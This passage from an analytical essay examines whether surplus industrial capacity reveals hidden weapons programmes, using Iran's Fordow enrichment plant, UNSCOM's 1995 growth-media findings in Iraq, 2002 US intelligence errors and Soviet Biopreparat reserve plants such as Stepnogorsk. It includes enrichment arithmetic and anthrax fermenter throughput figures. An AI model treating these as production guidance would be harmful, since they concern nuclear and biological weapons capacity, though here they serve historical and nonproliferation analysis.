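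The American talking points for the announcement, *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, said the plant was in a tunnel complex on a Revolutionary Guard base and claimed that only the most senior people in Iran's atomic energy organisation knew of it. They also acknowledged that the United States did not know which type of centrifuge Iran would install, so it could only roughly estimate the plant's output.

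The arithmetic supports the charge that Fordow could not supply a power reactor. At 0.79 SWU each, 3,000 first-generation centrifuges provide about 2,400 SWU a year and would need 40 years to make one year's fuel for Bushehr. But at the same output, even the 54,000 centrifuges Iran planned for Natanz would have supplied less than half of Bushehr's need. Being too small to fuel a reactor therefore does not by itself show whether a plant is meant for weapons or is an undersized civilian one.

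Ivan Oelrich and Ivanka Barzashka, of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), replied that Fordow was also too small to be of much use for weapons. Starting with natural uranium, a plant with a capacity of 2,400 SWU a year would take two years to produce enough enriched uranium for one weapon, and they thought Iran's centrifuges performed worse than most analysts assumed. In FAS's *Figuring Out Fordow*, Oelrich wrote that they found it quite plausible that Fordow was part of a network of secret plants and the only one that had been found.

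Iran had assured the IAEA that it had no other undeclared nuclear sites in operation or under construction. Oelrich thought this mattered because it would make any later discovery almost impossible to explain innocently. Barzashka was more sceptical, since Iran had its own definition of when it had to declare a plant. Within days of their article, Iran announced that it would build ten more enrichment plants. Oelrich thought this settled what Fordow was for, and wrote that it was becoming "harder and harder to give Iran the benefit of the doubt".

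That conclusion gave the announcement a lot of weight, but the promise of ten plants may have been a boast. Oelrich had warned in the same article against trusting Iran's boasts about its nuclear abilities. Publicly announced plants would also be poorly suited to a clandestine network. In early 2025, more than fifteen years later, the IAEA was still counting centrifuges only at Natanz and Fordow.

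Whether Fordow was too small for weapons also depends on what Iran would feed into it. The Wisconsin Project calculates that turning uranium already enriched to 3.5% into one bomb's worth takes about 955 SWU. On that basis Fordow could have made material for two weapons a year, close to the "bomb or two" of the 2009 briefing. Its size was therefore reasonable for making weapons material, although the feed would have had to come from Natanz, where inspectors might have noticed it was missing.

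Later evidence suggests that this was the plan. Iranian documents that Israel obtained in 2018, known as the nuclear archive, describe a military project that began in about 2002 to make weapons-grade uranium from low-enriched uranium. The World Nuclear Association identifies the project as Fordow, and says the atomic energy organisation had taken it over by 2009. If the documents are genuine, the Western leaders were right about why Iran started the plant. The documents don't show what Iran meant to do with it in 2009, because a government that had stopped a weapons programme might still finish the plant.

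Size was probably the weakest part of the case against Fordow. Iran called it a pilot plant, and 3,000 centrifuges is not an absurd number for one. But Iran already had a pilot plant at Natanz, which had started operating in 2003, so it had to explain why it needed a second one inside a mountain on a military base. Protection from air attack was a reasonable explanation, as the bombing of 2025 showed, but the years of secrecy were harder to explain.

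### Uranium enriched to 60%

In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%. The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this material. Civilian need explains this enrichment level much less easily than it explains the number of centrifuges. Bushehr uses fuel enriched to less than 5% and the Tehran reactor uses 19.75%, so neither can use uranium at 60%. Albright and colleagues reported that the IAEA had pointed out that Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons to produce such material.

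Uranium enriched to 60% is close to weapons grade because natural uranium contains so little uranium-235. Most of the work goes into removing the large amount of uranium-238 at the start. The World Nuclear Association estimates that enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the separative work needed to reach weapons grade. Going from 60% to weapons grade takes about 70 SWU per weapon, compared with 4,800 from natural uranium.

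Albright and colleagues calculated that Fordow could turn the 275 kilograms Iran held in February 2025 into 174 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for seven weapons, in three weeks. At the same ratio, 440.9 kilograms would be enough for eleven. Fordow produced most of the new material. After Iran began feeding the plant 20% uranium instead of 5% in December 2024, Fordow's output of 60% uranium rose almost sevenfold, to about 32 kilograms a month. Iran was using up its 20% stock about nine times as fast as it was replacing it.

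Iran said that it needed uranium enriched to 60% to make medical isotopes, and President Hassan Rouhani also presented the decision to enrich to that level as an answer to the attack on Natanz. Isotope producers can irradiate small targets made from highly enriched uranium, but they need the uranium as a solid. In February 2025, Iran held more than 99% of its 60% uranium as the gas that goes into centrifuges, ready for further enrichment, and only about 2 kilograms in any other form. In June 2026, a group of governments said that the stock had no civilian justification (Massoud, 2026, *Gulf and European states raise concern over Iran's nuclear programme*).

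The political reason is more believable. After the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, a growing stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium gave Iran something to trade and a shorter path to a bomb if bargaining failed. Iran made the material at sites that inspectors visited, which makes more sense as a way to pressure other governments than as a secret attempt to build a weapon.

The 60% stock is therefore strong evidence against a purely civilian programme but weak evidence that Iran had decided to build a weapon. A state that only wanted the option of building one, or wanted others to believe it was close to having one, would have built up the same stock.

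### What intelligence agencies and inspectors concluded

American intelligence agencies also distinguished between keeping the option of building nuclear weapons and deciding to build them. In their 2007 estimate, they concluded that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003 but was at least keeping open the option of developing weapons. At the 2009 briefing on Fordow, officials declined to say whether the government now believed that Iran was definitely pursuing nuclear weapons. By March 2025, Iran had far more centrifuges and a large stock of uranium enriched to 60%, but the agencies still judged in their annual threat assessment that it was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003.

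Albright and colleagues disagreed, writing in the same month that Iran's work on turning uranium into a weapon was "steadily making progress", out of sight of inspectors. The IAEA had assessed that Iran used undeclared nuclear material at a site called Lavisan-Shian and planned to use more at Marivan, which Albright and colleagues connect with a planned test of a nuclear explosive design. The American judgement about 2003 already allowed for an earlier weapons programme, so evidence of past work does not contradict it, though evidence that the work continued would.

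Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in 2026 that the agency had no evidence of a structured programme to make nuclear weapons. This is much weaker evidence that Iran had no such programme than it would be if his inspectors had not lost most of their access. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked again from February 2026, and Iran had kept the IAEA out of the damaged plants since the first strikes.

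In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material from peaceful use. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the agency could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, or of about 8,600 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The Iranian news site Tabnak, which published a Persian text of the report in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), commented correctly that it does not prove any diversion. The finding concerns what the agency can check, and it would be the same if all the uranium were lying under rubble.

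The agency was also concerned about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is ambiguous evidence too. At a meeting of the IAEA's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran told the agency that monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack, but said it was committed to resuming it when conditions allowed (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). A state hiding a weapons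 programme would keep inspectors out, but so might one that feared its enemies would use inspectors' findings to choose targets, and Iran had been bombed twice in nine months.

Capacity is now a poor guide to the danger. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the plants whose centrifuges the IAEA used to count, and Asharq Al-Awsat, in *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026), reported that in October Grossi saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild them. But converting all 440.9 kilograms to weapons grade would take only about 800 SWU. On Ofek's figures for one of Iran's newer centrifuges, 350 machines could do that in less than a year. In 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA the access it needed to track centrifuge production, and the agency says it cannot reconstruct the missing record. A hidden plant of that size would have between 1% and 1.5% of the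 capacity needed to fuel Bushehr, so looking for capacity beyond civilian need would not reveal it.

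## Why was the inference right about Iraq in 1995 and wrong in 2002?

In 1995, UN inspectors confronted Iraq over a purchase of bacterial growth media almost 200 times as large as its hospitals' yearly use, and Iraq eventually admitted that it had made biological weapons agents. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq was making chemical and biological weapons again, pointing to renovated civilian factories and to chlorine plants that Iraq's water supply did not seem to need. Both arguments treated an excess over civilian need as a sign of a hidden weapons programme, but the inspectors had measured the excess, while the intelligence agencies had mostly inferred it.

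### A feed factory in the desert

The inspectors worked for the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council set up in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Iraq's main factory for biological weapons agents was Al Hakam, a site in the desert 60 kilometres from Baghdad, but in May 1991 Iraq told the UN that it was a civilian plant that would later make vaccines or products such as single-cell protein, an animal feed made by growing microbes in fermenters. According to *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq*, a history by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that replaced UNSCOM in 1999, Iraq built the plant between March and December 1988 without any foreign contractors. The plant made botulinum toxin from 1989 and anthrax from 1990.

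The cover story was plausible because Iraq had a real civilian biotechnology industry. UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme* describes Iraq's effort to expand it between 1977 and 1983 for farming and health. Iraq acquired a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant, a baby milk factory and, at Al Taji, a pilot plant for single-cell protein, which the Soviet Union was also producing. The weapons programme later took over the Al Taji plant, made botulinum toxin there in 1988 and moved some of its equipment to Al Hakam. Coalition aircraft did not bomb Al Hakam in the 1991 war because nobody had identified it as a weapons site. They destroyed the baby milk factory, mistakenly believing it was an important part of the biological programme.

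When inspectors first visited Al Hakam in September 1991, they noticed air defences around the perimeter, bunker-like buildings spaced far apart and equipment from other sites. They thought Iraq had built the plant in a great hurry and had a weak economic case for making feed or biopesticide there.

FAS's *Al Hakam / Al Hakum* reproduces details that UNSCOM later reported. The animal house had high-efficiency filters on both the incoming and the outgoing air. Iraq said they prevented the spread of animal diseases, but a building for feeding trials would not need them, whereas one for experiments with infectious agents would. A potential supplier told UNSCOM that Iraq had ordered a similar system for a laboratory building. Iraq denied this and, when UNSCOM asked for the ventilation plan, said that page was lost. Iraq had also falsified the paperwork for a fermenter by naming another site as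 its destination. It now called Al Hakam one of the world's largest single-cell protein plants, but could not produce any public announcement of it.

Most of these features made Al Hakam the wrong kind of plant for its declared purpose. Only the economic objection concerned how much feed Iraq might want. None of them proved that Iraq had made weapons there, and the samples inspectors took in 1991 tested negative. Iraq had cleaned its production sites before the first biological inspection team arrived, removed the records, rearranged the equipment and prepared cover stories.

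In 1994 UNSCOM nearly dropped the case. *Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare*, a chronology by Guthrie and Robinson (2007), summarises an account by Tim Trevan, a former UNSCOM official. That April, 21 inspectors visited 30 sites. Their internal report concluded that Iraq could not make biological weapons at Al Hakam because the plant lacked proper containment, the sealed rooms and equipment that protect workers from dangerous microbes. The report recommended further monitoring, but it cleared the foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Dawrah and two other vaccine plants, and concluded that UNSCOM now knew all it needed to know about Iraq's biological work. Some of the inspectors and UNSCOM's own analysts were furious. Trevan was an insider writing almost five years later, but UNMOVIC confirms that inspectors had assumed that the low level of containment ruled out dangerous microbes.

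Iraq had produced anthrax at Al Hakam without that protection. The inspectors would not have grown anthrax in such a building, and they assumed that Iraq would not either. Poor containment is expected in a feed factory, but it is also quite likely in a weapons plant built in nine months with whatever equipment the government can take from other sites.

The team was wrong about Al Dawrah too. A foreign company had built that plant to make vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease, which is endemic in Iraq. In 1990 the weapons programme took it over, stopped vaccine production and made botulinum toxin there. Inspectors who visited between 1991 and 1995 saw that the plant could make the toxin, but they found no change to its original design and judged it legitimate. Looking for surplus capacity would not have helped them, because the plant had been built to meet a real civilian need.

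### 39 tonnes of growth media

UNSCOM made progress by tracing what Iraq had bought. In autumn 1994 it reviewed everything it had learned from inspections, talks with Iraq and cooperating governments. As part of this review it attempted a material balance, which compares what a state acquired with what it used, destroyed or still holds. UNSCOM could apply this method to equipment and to growth media, the nutrient mixtures used to grow bacteria, but not to biological agents themselves, because the agents multiply.

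Iraq acknowledged that the Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division, a state purchasing office, imported nearly 39,000 kilograms of growth media in 1988. It said the media were for the Ministry of Health, whose hospital laboratories use them to identify infections. FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program* reproduces UNSCOM's comparison of the shipment with hospital needs.

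| | Hospital use | The 1988 imports |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Under 200 kg a year, by Iraq's own figures | Nearly 39,000 kg |
| Packaging | 0.1 to 1 kg | Drums of 25 to 100 kg |
| Types | A wide range | A few types, without those hospitals use most |

The imported growth media would have lasted Iraq's hospitals at least 195 years. The manufacturer guaranteed the media for four to five years, so the hospitals could have used at most about 1,000 kilograms before the guarantee ran out, and the other 97% would have been wasted. The drums were also too large for hospitals, because media spoil quickly once opened, and even the smallest drum held more than six weeks' supply for the whole country.

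Iraq said that the quantity and the packaging were a one-off mistake. This explanation was worth considering, since Heuer warned analysts against seeing a plan behind every blunder. A purchasing clerk could order far too much, and an order of 39 tonnes would probably come in large drums, so the packaging adds less to the case than it seems to. But a clerk who ordered a hundred times too much for hospitals would still have ordered the types of growth media that hospitals use. Iraq bought a narrow selection suited to anthrax and botulinum, two of the bacteria it admitted having studied for military purposes.

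UNSCOM could also check some of Iraq's statements with foreign companies. Iraq could clean a fermenter to remove evidence, but it did not control those companies' order records. Iraq flatly denied trying to order virulent strains of anthrax, but the potential supplier confirmed that it had.

Some of the other equipment evidence was less reliable. UNSCOM reported that in 1989 Iraq had obtained a spray dryer, supposedly for biopesticides, that could turn bacteria into particles of 1 to 10 micrometres, a size that suits biological weapons but not biopesticides. UNMOVIC later recorded that Iraq's attempts to buy special dryers had failed, and inspectors never found evidence that it had dried an agent in bulk. The dryer was therefore reasonable evidence that Iraq wanted to produce dried agent, but weak evidence that it had succeeded.

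### From denial to admission

After its review, UNSCOM carried out more inspections and interviewed over 50 Iraqis. In February 1995 it told Iraq that it believed Al Hakam was a weapons plant. Iraq denied this, and in March submitted a new declaration, claiming that ten people had done a little defensive research between 1985 and 1990 and written ten papers. UNSCOM saw no point in checking a document that contradicted so much of what it knew.

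The deadlock lasted until the summer. Iraq said it would provide more information in late June or early July if it saw progress towards its return to the international community. On 1 July 1995 it admitted for the first time that it had run an offensive programme from 1986 to 1990 and had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. It still denied having put them into weapons.

Iraq still had to account for the growth media after the admission, because it had to say how much agent it had produced and each batch would have used some of the media. FAS reports a strong suspicion at UNSCOM that Iraq had adjusted its new figures for production and media use until they accounted for the missing amount. A material balance can therefore expose a false account, but the state may then give a new one that fits the balance.

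In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's military industries and overseen its biological programme, defected. On 17 August the government withdrew the declaration it had submitted thirteen days earlier. It now admitted to more agents and more sites, including Al Dawrah, and to having filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads, all of which it said it had destroyed in 1991. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in May and June 1996.

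Iraq made its first admission under pressure over the growth media, before Kamel left, although its hopes of escaping sanctions probably affected the timing. The balance could not, however, reveal the bombs and warheads or lead inspectors to Al Dawrah. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, reported in *Biological Warfare* (2004) that Iraq greatly expanded Al Hakam between 1992 and 1994, while inspectors were visiting the country. Iraq installed new fermenters and put up large buildings for still bigger ones. The group concluded that Iraq meant to return to biological weapons when it could.

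### Chlorine, vaccines and castor oil

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. In October 2002, when the United States was considering war, its intelligence agencies stated in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgement, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was producing more. A CIA paper published the same month, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), made an argument from surplus capacity.

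The CIA's best examples were the chlorine and phenol plants at a site called Fallujah II. Both chemicals have ordinary uses but are also used to make the ingredients of blister and nerve agents. Iraq had three other chlorine plants with much higher capacity for civilian production, and it imported chlorine under the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let it sell oil to pay for civilian goods. The CIA said these plants and imports were more than enough for water treatment. Since 1997 Iraq had imported 15 million kilograms of chlorine, used 10 million and kept 5 million in stock. The CIA said this suggested that Iraq had diverted some of its domestically produced chlorine to work such as making chemical weapons.

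The conclusion does not follow from the figures, which account for all the chlorine Iraq imported. The CIA seems to have reasoned that because Iraq had imported chlorine to spare, it had no civilian use for the chlorine it made itself, which must have gone somewhere else. But this assumes that Iraq's plants were producing substantial amounts, and the CIA cited their capacity without saying how much they produced.

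A state may also want to make something it can import. The National Intelligence Estimate judged Iraq's new chlorine capacity unlikely to be civilian because permitted imports already met civilian needs. Iran's critics reason the same way when they exclude Bushehr's fuel from Iran's needs because Russia supplies it. But Iraq's imports came through a UN programme that other governments could restrict or end, so Iraq could reasonably want a domestic supply.

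After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found that the plants could not have produced much surplus. *Case Study*, the Silberman-Robb commission's 2005 review of the intelligence on Iraq for the US president, summarises the findings. The chlorine plants had corroded condensers and could make chlorine only in water solution. Many chemical plants were running at less than half their capacity, and chlorine was short across the country. The shortage is hard to reconcile with a stock of 5 million kilograms, unless Iraq could not distribute what it had or the figure was out of date. Either way, the plants' nominal capacity had misled the analysts.

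The argument about biological weapons relied less on numbers. In its paper, the CIA said that Iraq could quickly convert legitimate vaccine and biopesticide plants to weapons work and might already have done so. Because Iraq had improved or expanded "nominally 'civilian'" sites previously tied to weapons work, the CIA inferred that the biological programme was active and in most respects larger than before the Gulf War.

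Iraq's weapons programme had used ordinary civilian plants, so repairs to such plants looked suspicious in 2002, but they were weak evidence of a weapons programme. Al Dawrah, a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant, had made botulinum toxin in 1990, but the disease was still endemic in Iraq. The UN had permanently disabled the plant's air-handling system in 1996, so Iraq would presumably have needed a good deal of building work to make vaccine there again. Renovation was therefore about as likely with a weapons programme as without one, which means a likelihood ratio close to 1.

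A castor oil factory also came under suspicion. Castor beans contain ricin, a poison that Iraq had studied as a weapon before 1991. An intelligence source reported that Iraq had built the factory and could use it to make sarin, a nerve agent that is not made from castor beans. The commission found that analysts knew this was technically wrong but still took the report to mean that the factory could make both sarin and ricin.

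### What inspectors and the survey group found

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and, according to Kerr's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004), told the Security Council before the invasion that they had no evidence of Iraq restarting its chemical and biological programmes. IAEA inspectors tested a similar inference about nuclear sites, where President George W. Bush had said in October 2002 that Iraq was reconstructing buildings. In March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no sign of nuclear activity in the buildings that Iraq had rebuilt or put up since 1998.

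The Iraq Survey Group had much more time and access, and it came to the same conclusion about weapons programmes. Iraq appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. The group found no direct evidence that Iraq had planned a new biological programme after 1996 or worked on biological agents for military use. It also found no chemical weapons stockpile and no credible sign that production had resumed after 1991. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings about Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006), the group also investigated whether Iraq had improved its civilian chemical industry to support weapons work. Iraq could not make nerve agents. Its industry could have made mustard agent, but the group found no production unit that Iraq had set up to make a chemical agent or its key ingredients.

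The survey group still thought that Saddam Hussein had never stopped intending to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended, and that better civilian plants would have helped him do so. It also judged that Iraq could have restarted a basic biological weapons programme within weeks or months. Iraq's dual-use industry was therefore fair evidence that the country could resume weapons work, but the American agencies had presented it as evidence that a programme was already running.

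### How the reviews explained the error

The Silberman-Robb commission found that the surplus argument was only a supporting part of the case. Most of the confidence came from other evidence that turned out to be wrong. The judgement about biological weapons depended largely on "Curveball", the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who made up a story about mobile weapons laboratories and told it to a foreign intelligence service.

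The 2002 judgement about Iraq's chemical weapons depended mainly on satellite pictures of a type of tanker truck that Iraq had used around such weapons in the 1980s. Analysts saw the trucks at ammunition depots and concluded that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. They then inferred that Iraq must have distributed the weapons to its forces, and so must have recently resumed production. After the war, investigators learned that Iraq also used these trucks to carry water. Truck movements may have seemed to increase from March 2002 partly because the United States was photographing more sites.

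The Senate committee called this "layering" in its July 2004 report. Each conclusion relied on the one before it, and the estimate did not warn readers that all of them would fail if the trucks were innocent. Belief in the mobile biological laboratories also helped persuade the chemical weapons analysts, according to a CIA analyst who told the commission that "much of the CW confidence was built on the BW confidence".

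The commission thought it reasonable for analysts to start from the hypothesis that Iraq still had weapons. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, hidden his programmes and obstructed inspectors, and only a few of his closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy weapons and stop work. But analysts wrongly let the hypothesis become a presumption. They began to ask for proof that Iraq did not have weapons, and some treated evidence against their view as a sign of successful deception. When pictures showed a wall across the route that Curveball's mobile laboratories supposedly took, analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool satellites.

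The commission and the Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their conclusions. But three Democratic senators argued in a separate view that the administration's public statements and repeated requests had pressured analysts.

### Comparing the two cases

In 1995 the estimate of need could have been badly wrong without changing the conclusion. Iraq itself had supplied the figure of less than 200 kilograms a year, and its declarations were imprecise and kept changing. But hospitals would have had to use about 40 times that amount to finish the media within five years. Even at ten times the declared figure, about three quarters of the media would have gone to waste. Iraq's chlorine imports, by contrast, were only 1.5 times what it had used, so a 50 percent increase in civilian use would have removed the excess. The CIA also counted only water treatment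 as a civilian need, although industry uses chlorine to make plastics, solvents and bleach.

In 1995, UNSCOM also knew that a particular quantity of growth media had entered Iraq, and Iraq could not explain what had happened to a large part of it. In 2002, nobody had measured the chlorine that Iraq was supposed to have diverted. The commission found that analysts had based their estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile, 100 to 500 tonnes, largely on gaps in Iraq's accounts and on what Iraq could have produced with its plants and unaccounted-for chemicals.

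A gap in a state's weapons accounts is much weaker evidence of hidden weapons when the state has destroyed weapons secretly. Iraq destroyed its undeclared weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and did not keep records that could prove it. It sometimes had reasons for secrecy other than hiding weapons. A CIA review described by the Senate committee found that Iraq had concealed documents about the destruction of its Scud missile propellant because they would have revealed that it had made propellant itself, and it feared that the UN would destroy the plant. American analysts saw the gap and concluded that Iraq was hiding missiles.

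Access was also much better in 1995. UNSCOM could return to a site, question the staff and require Iraqi officials to explain contradictions. Physical access was not enough, though, since inspectors had visited Al Hakam and Al Dawrah for years without establishing that they were part of the biological programme. Tips from governments did not help much either. According to UNMOVIC, none of the undeclared or suspected sites that governments sent inspectors to had been part of the programme, and the governments' lists did not include Al Hakam or Al Dawrah.

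By October 2002 the United States had gone almost four years without inspectors in Iraq, and the UN's monitoring equipment there no longer worked. Inspections resumed before the war, but they had little effect on American conclusions. The Senate committee reported that the agencies' judgements on chemical and biological weapons did not change in the papers they published after the estimate. The agencies gave the committee no assessments of the UN's biological inspection findings, and only the State Department's intelligence bureau provided any assessment of the chemical inspections. The bureau pointed out that the suspicious trucks were water trucks with legitimate uses, and that Iraq might have given inspectors a plausible account of activity at one site.

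UNSCOM could also test Iraq's innocent explanation, that someone had made a purchasing error, and the selection of growth media did not fit it. In 2002 the analysts gave too little weight to the innocent explanations available. The Senate committee concluded that the agencies should have told readers it was "equally possible" that the renovated biological plants had nothing to do with weapons. An obvious alternative explanation for the chemical industry's growth was that Iraq had more money to spend, and the survey group attributed part of the growth after 1996 to income from the Oil-for-Food Programme.

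Analysts also overlooked bad administration. Most agencies believed that Iraq wanted high-strength aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges, although the tubes matched the dimensions and material of those in rockets Iraq had declared in 1996. Their specifications seemed too tight for a rocket. The survey group found that Iraqi engineers were trying to make the rocket more accurate, and that bureaucratic inefficiency and fear of senior officials probably helped to keep the specifications so tight.

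American analysts expected the worst of Iraq because they had underestimated it in the past. Before the Gulf War they estimated that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, and Iraq later declared 30,165. They also failed to see how far its nuclear programme had advanced. In 1995 UNSCOM confirmed that Iraq had lied about civilian plants, and analysts remembered this when they assessed vaccine factories and chlorine. This history justified starting with a high probability that Iraq had weapons, but it did not make a renovated vaccine factory stronger evidence. It also encouraged analysts to count Iraq's record twice, once in their starting assumption and again in their reading of each new fact.

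Iraq also continued some of the activities that had exposed its earlier biological weapons programme. Scientists at an agricultural and biological research centre at Tuwaitha worked on single-cell protein until the 2003 invasion. They also tried to develop growth media that Iraq could make itself and that would be suitable for producing biological agents in bulk. This work would have alarmed anyone who had learned from Al Hakam, but the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that the protein work was a cover story this time or that the media were meant specifically for weapons.

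## How was Soviet biological weapons capacity hidden in civilian industry?

The Soviet Union put much of its biological weapons work inside a civilian organisation that also made medicines, and it kept several factories ready to produce weapons agents in a war. American and British officials had suspected an illegal programme since at least 1979, but they learned its extent only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. They could not have discovered this by measuring industrial capacity, because Soviet industry was so large that the reserve factories did not stand out.

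### A weapons network with a real drug business

In 1972, the year the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, its government set up a secret council of military, health, agriculture and science officials to direct research in molecular biology and genetics. A year later it created Biopreparat to carry out the council's programmes. According to Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov (1999), in *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*, Biopreparat consisted of some 40 research institutes and factories. It officially belonged to Glavmikrobioprom, the civilian agency in charge of the microbiological industry, but the Ministry of Defence paid for it, a lieutenant general ran it and a military directorate supervised its work. Much of their account of this structure comes from Anthony Rimmington, a British specialist on Soviet biotechnology.

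Biopreparat had a real civilian business. It controlled the world's second-largest antibiotics industry and exported medicines and veterinary products to many developing countries. Western sources believed that up to 2,000 of its 9,000 scientific employees were experts on deadly pathogens. That leaves at least 7,000 with other expertise, although some of them could have helped with weapons too. If a foreign visitor had asked why the Soviet Union needed so many microbiologists, officials could have truthfully cited civilian work for most of them.

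Some of the civilian science existed because of the weapons programme. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, knew that Soviet biology lagged behind the West and wanted money for genetic engineering. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) concludes that he got the money by stressing the military uses. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the party leadership would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is accurate, but most of the former weapons scientists he and a colleague interviewed regarded Ovchinnikov as the most influential advocate of the new programme.

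The colleague was Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland. Their history of the programme appeared in 2012, and *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, gives the total staff as 65,000. Much of what they know comes from Biopreparat's employees, because the military's records are still secret. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about decisions at the top, so the history has much more detail about what the institutes and factories did than about how the army meant to use their products.

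### How a reserve weapons plant worked

Mobilization capacity is factory capacity that a state keeps idle or in civilian use in peacetime and intends to use for arms production in war. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts at least seven or eight biological plants of this kind, which together could have started making thousands of tonnes of agent within a year of an order. Bozheyeva and colleagues count six within Biopreparat. The map in *Biohazard*, by former Biopreparat deputy director Ken Alibek, has a separate symbol for reserve facilities "to be activated in time of war".

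The best-documented example is at Stepnogorsk, in northern Kazakhstan, and it began with an ordinary factory. In August 1970 the Soviet leadership decreed that the microbiological industry should grow faster, and Glavmikrobioprom ordered a plant called Progress to help meet that goal. Progress employed 2,000 people and made herbicides, ethanol and animal feed additives.

Construction of a second plant began next to Progress in 1982. Its official name was the Scientific Experimental and Production Base, but the site was secret, and outsiders knew it only by a post office box number. Progress supplied its electricity and heat, and a former deputy director of Progress managed the construction. The weapons plant could therefore draw on a trained workforce and a power supply that already had a civilian explanation.

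The staff then prepared for production by testing laboratory methods at factory scale and writing the technical instructions. Between 1984 and 1987 the authorities moved core specialists and equipment to Stepnogorsk from a military institute in Sverdlovsk, which had curtailed its anthrax work after an accidental release of spores in 1979 killed about 70 people. Alibek was director of Stepnogorsk at the time, and by the end of the decade his team had developed a new anthrax weapons agent. This work broke the Biological Weapons Convention even though the plant never reached full production.

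In the meantime the plant also developed some civilian products, including vaccines, herbicides and medicines, but most of its large equipment was held in reserve for what Soviet planners called the "special time", meaning mobilization for total war. If ordered to mobilize, the staff would have run the buildings as a single production line. They would have prepared nutrient broth in one building and piped it to fermenters in the next. Workers in bunkers would have loaded the finished agent into small bombs, and others would have kept it in refrigerated stores with their own railway line.

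A plant held in reserve has no stockpile for inspectors to find. It also leaves fewer purchases to trace. Bulk imports of growth media exposed Iraq's biological weapons program, but a reserve plant doesn't need growth media in bulk until mobilization begins.

### Could Stepnogorsk have made 300 tonnes of anthrax?

The usual figure for Stepnogorsk's capacity is 300 tonnes of weapons-grade anthrax in ten months. Bozheyeva and colleagues attribute it to "Western experts", but their note cites a single interview with an unnamed US Defense Department official in May 1998. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, gives the same figure in *Joint Stock Company "Biomedpreparat-Engineering Center"*, but it lists their paper among its sources, so it is not independent confirmation.

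The plant's own reported output does not support 300 tonnes. Bozheyeva and colleagues, again relying on a Defense Department interview that month, say it could make 1.5 tonnes of concentrated bacterial slurry in a three-day cycle. Ten months has room for about 101 cycles, which gives

101 × 1.5 ≈ 150 tonnes

or half the usual figure. Turning slurry into a dry product would reduce the weight further.

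The supply of nutrient broth gives a rough check on how much agent the plant could make. The main building had ten fermenters of 20 cubic metres each. Filling all ten every three days would take about 24,000 tonnes of broth a year, and the building that prepared the broth could make about 30,000, a reasonable match. Making 300 tonnes of agent in ten months at the same yield would have required broth at a rate of about 48,000 tonnes a year.

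The official may have assumed higher yields or a faster cycle, or repeated an estimate of what the Soviet designers intended. Leitenberg's total of thousands of tonnes a year also fits the higher figure better. Eight plants the size of Stepnogorsk would make about 2,900 tonnes a year at the 300-tonne rate and about 1,500 at the 150-tonne rate, though the plants may have differed. It seems safest to treat 300 tonnes as an upper estimate from one source and 150 as a better guide to what the equipment could do.

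The difference matters little for intent. No vaccine programme needs 150 tonnes of anthrax either, and the plant had machines for filling bombs.

### Why size gave little away

Stepnogorsk's ten production fermenters held 200 cubic metres in total, so a wartime reserve of eight such plants would have held 1,600. If civilian Soviet industry had 20,000 cubic metres of fermenters, a round figure invented for illustration, the entire reserve would have added 8% to the national total. Estimates of a single reactor's enrichment needs differ by more than that, and those needs are far easier to estimate than a country's needs for antibiotics, feed additives and ethanol.

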